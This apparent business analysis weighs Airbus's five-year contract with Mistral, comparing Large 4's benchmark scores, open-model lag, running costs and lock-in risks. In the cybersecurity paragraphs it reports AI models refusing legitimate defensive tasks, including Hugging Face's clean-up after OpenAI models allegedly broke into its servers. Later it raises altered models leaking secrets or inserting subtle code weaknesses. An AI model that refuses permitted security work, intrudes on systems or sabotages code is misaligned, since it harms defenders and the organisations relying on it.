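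Large 4 came tenth of the 23 models in that comparison. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, scored 36. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) gives an earlier score of 38 for Large 4, but that score is not comparable because it comes from the previous version of the index, which had easier tests. The preview was behind open models from four Chinese companies in that version too.

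How much this matters to Airbus depends on the work. Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated from the index that Large 4 scored 40.6 in knowledge work but only 13.0 in science. Amazon (2026) published results with a similar pattern on 1 December. In independent runs of AutomationBench-AA, one of the knowledge-work tests, Large 4 scored 57.8, against 69.5 for Opus 5.5 and 73.3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On a test of scientific research tasks, it scored 3.1, against 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra. Amazon ran the science test itself and was promoting a competing model, but Large 4 also scored low in science on the index.

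Airbus loses something by using Large 4 to draft and revise manuals, but probably not much, particularly if it supplies the facts from its own database. Design is a bigger concern, because Mensch's plan relies on language models to reason like engineers, and Large 4 is weakest at reasoning about technical problems. None of these tests covers Mistral's physics models, on which much of the design work would depend.

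Mistral called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but that claim depends on which models are compared. Mistral based it partly on a score of 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 19.3% in Mistral's comparison, but two days earlier Artificial Analysis had published a score of 28% for what seems to be a newer version of that model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, Large 4 led the open models in Mistral's comparison with 41%, but Kimi K3.1 Pro had already scored 67%, and its weights became public six days later.

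Mistral could still claim to have the best open model from outside China until 1 December, when Amazon released the weights of its own model, Ergo. Ergo beat Large 4 on both of the tests above, on a coding test called DeepSWE (74.2 to 59.1), and on software tasks from Amazon's own businesses (65.4 to 39.4).

The cybersecurity results are more useful to Airbus, which wants to use these models to investigate attacks. Stock called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but in Mistral's own chart it scores 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, while two Chinese open models score 56% and 57%. Maier points out that some leading closed models scored near zero on one of the component tests because they refused the task. Such refusals can hinder defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security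 team found that Anthropic's models refused much of the clean-up work, so it switched to an open model from Z.ai. Airbus's investigators may well prefer a somewhat weaker model that does what they ask.

A lag in months is easier to compare with a five-year contract than a score is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a closed model had first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. He did not include Large 4, but it trails Ergo, so its lag is probably more than six months. On cybersecurity, the best open model was six to seven months behind, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI.

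Airbus could tolerate a constant lag of that length for most of its documents. A growing lag would be more of a problem, and the evidence on whether the lag is growing is mixed. The gap between the best open and closed models on the index rose from 3 points to 12 when Artificial Analysis introduced its harder version. The open models hadn't become worse, so the older tests had probably understated the gap.

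Large 4 may also be expensive to run. Nolan reported that the preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability, and LeMagIT's *Open weight* (2026) called this the model's biggest weakness. Mistral says the released version produces 30% fewer tokens on Terminal-Bench and uses 47% fewer per coding task than GLM-5.3. On Airbus's own servers, fewer tokens would let each machine serve more people.

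### The case for five years, and against

Rebuilding a process takes longer than testing a tool. To change how it produces manuals, Airbus has to connect old databases, agree new approval steps with its specialists and retrain writers before it can measure the result. Its earlier design platform took longer than the company first hoped. A one-year contract would push the joint teams towards quick demonstrations, and Airbus has already had about 600 of those. Mistral's engineers also become more useful as they learn where the records are and which mistakes matter, and Mistral has more reason to keep them on the project if it knows Airbus will remain a customer.

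Security of supply is another argument for Mistral. In June 2026, a U.S. export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. If Airbus had been using one of them to prepare certification documents, its engineers would have had to switch models or go back to writing the documents themselves partway through. That is a reason to use open-weight models, from Mistral or anyone else, but using them doesn't require a five-year contract.

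A five-year commitment is risky partly because the field changes quickly. When Airbus announced the deal, ChatGPT was only three and a half years old. Faury mentioned that some people doubt that language models will lead to AI that understands the physical world. If they are right, in 2029 Airbus may want a kind of model that Mistral doesn't make. The commitment also gives Mistral less reason to win Airbus over every year.

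Airbus can estimate the cost of being tied to a weaker model. In the manual example, a competitor's model that saved another half hour per revision would be worth €400,000 a year. If switching cost €1 million, because Airbus had to rebuild the data connections and retrain its writers, Airbus would need two and a half years to recover the money. Managers in the third year of the contract would probably stay with the weaker model, especially if Airbus had promised to keep paying for it. If switching cost only €200,000, Airbus would recover the money in six months.

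### What limits the risk

Airbus can reduce the cost of switching models by treating the model as one replaceable part. It would own the connections to its databases and the software that checks drafts, and connect the model to both through a standard interface. It would also keep a few hundred old revisions with their approved results as a private test. Every quarter, its staff could run Mistral's newest model and two competitors on that test and compare their errors and the time needed to correct them. Airbus should not show the test to any supplier, including Mistral, because a future model may then be trained on the answers.

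Such a test is useful only if Airbus can act on the result. It appears free to do so, since it still works with Google and others. Another Mistral customer, the French security company Orange Cyberdefense, gets early access to a cybersecurity version of Large 4 but says it remains "agnostic" about suppliers, according to Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026).

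Airbus has fewer models to choose from for sensitive work, because the model has to run on its own machines or on a trusted cloud. Ergo's release has widened the choice a little, although LeMagIT's *Amazon Ergo* (2026) warns that the model's size makes it difficult to run on a customer's premises. Large 4 is about as big, so it has the same drawback.

The Chinese models are better, but Stock argued that China might restrict their export and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Stock was promoting a competitor to those models. A closed network would block most leaks, but it would not stop a coding model from adding a subtle weakness to a program. Few European defence ministries are likely to accept that risk.

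Large 4's public licence also protects Airbus. Maier reports that anyone may download the model, modify it and use it commercially, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. Airbus could therefore keep using Large 4 internally after 2031, whatever the contract's undisclosed exit terms. But a tool that airlines used over the internet might count as a service and require the separate licence. Mistral could also keep later models closed, so this protection applies only to weights it has already released.

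How quickly an old copy of a model loses value depends on the task. A model that can revise a pump procedure in 2026 can still do so in 2031, and Airbus may even welcome a model that never changes, because it would have to test it only once. A model used for cybersecurity would lose value faster, because after five years it would face attackers using current models. A coding assistant would fall in between, since much of the military code stays the same while programmers' expectations rise.

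Mistral says its approach ensures that customers "are never locked into a single vendor's roadmap, pricing or availability". This is largely true of the published model weights, but much less so of the rest of what Airbus is buying. If Airbus builds its workflows inside Vibe, Mistral's agent, it would have to rebuild them to switch vendors. It may also be unable to take physics models trained on its simulations with it, depending on who owns them. A certified function on board an aircraft would be the hardest to replace, since a new model would need new evidence for the aviation authority.

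Airbus's influence over Mistral's roadmap doesn't help much here either. Airbus can persuade Mistral to prioritize work on certification evidence, but it can't give Mistral the computing power it needs to match Anthropic or OpenAI.

Airbus could also come to depend on Mistral's people. After two years, a Mistral engineer may be the only person who knows why the drafting tool treats one family of wiring diagrams differently. That engineer might leave, or move to another customer when the contract ends. If the Airbus experts on the joint teams write part of the software instead of just supplying data, Airbus will still have someone who can maintain it.
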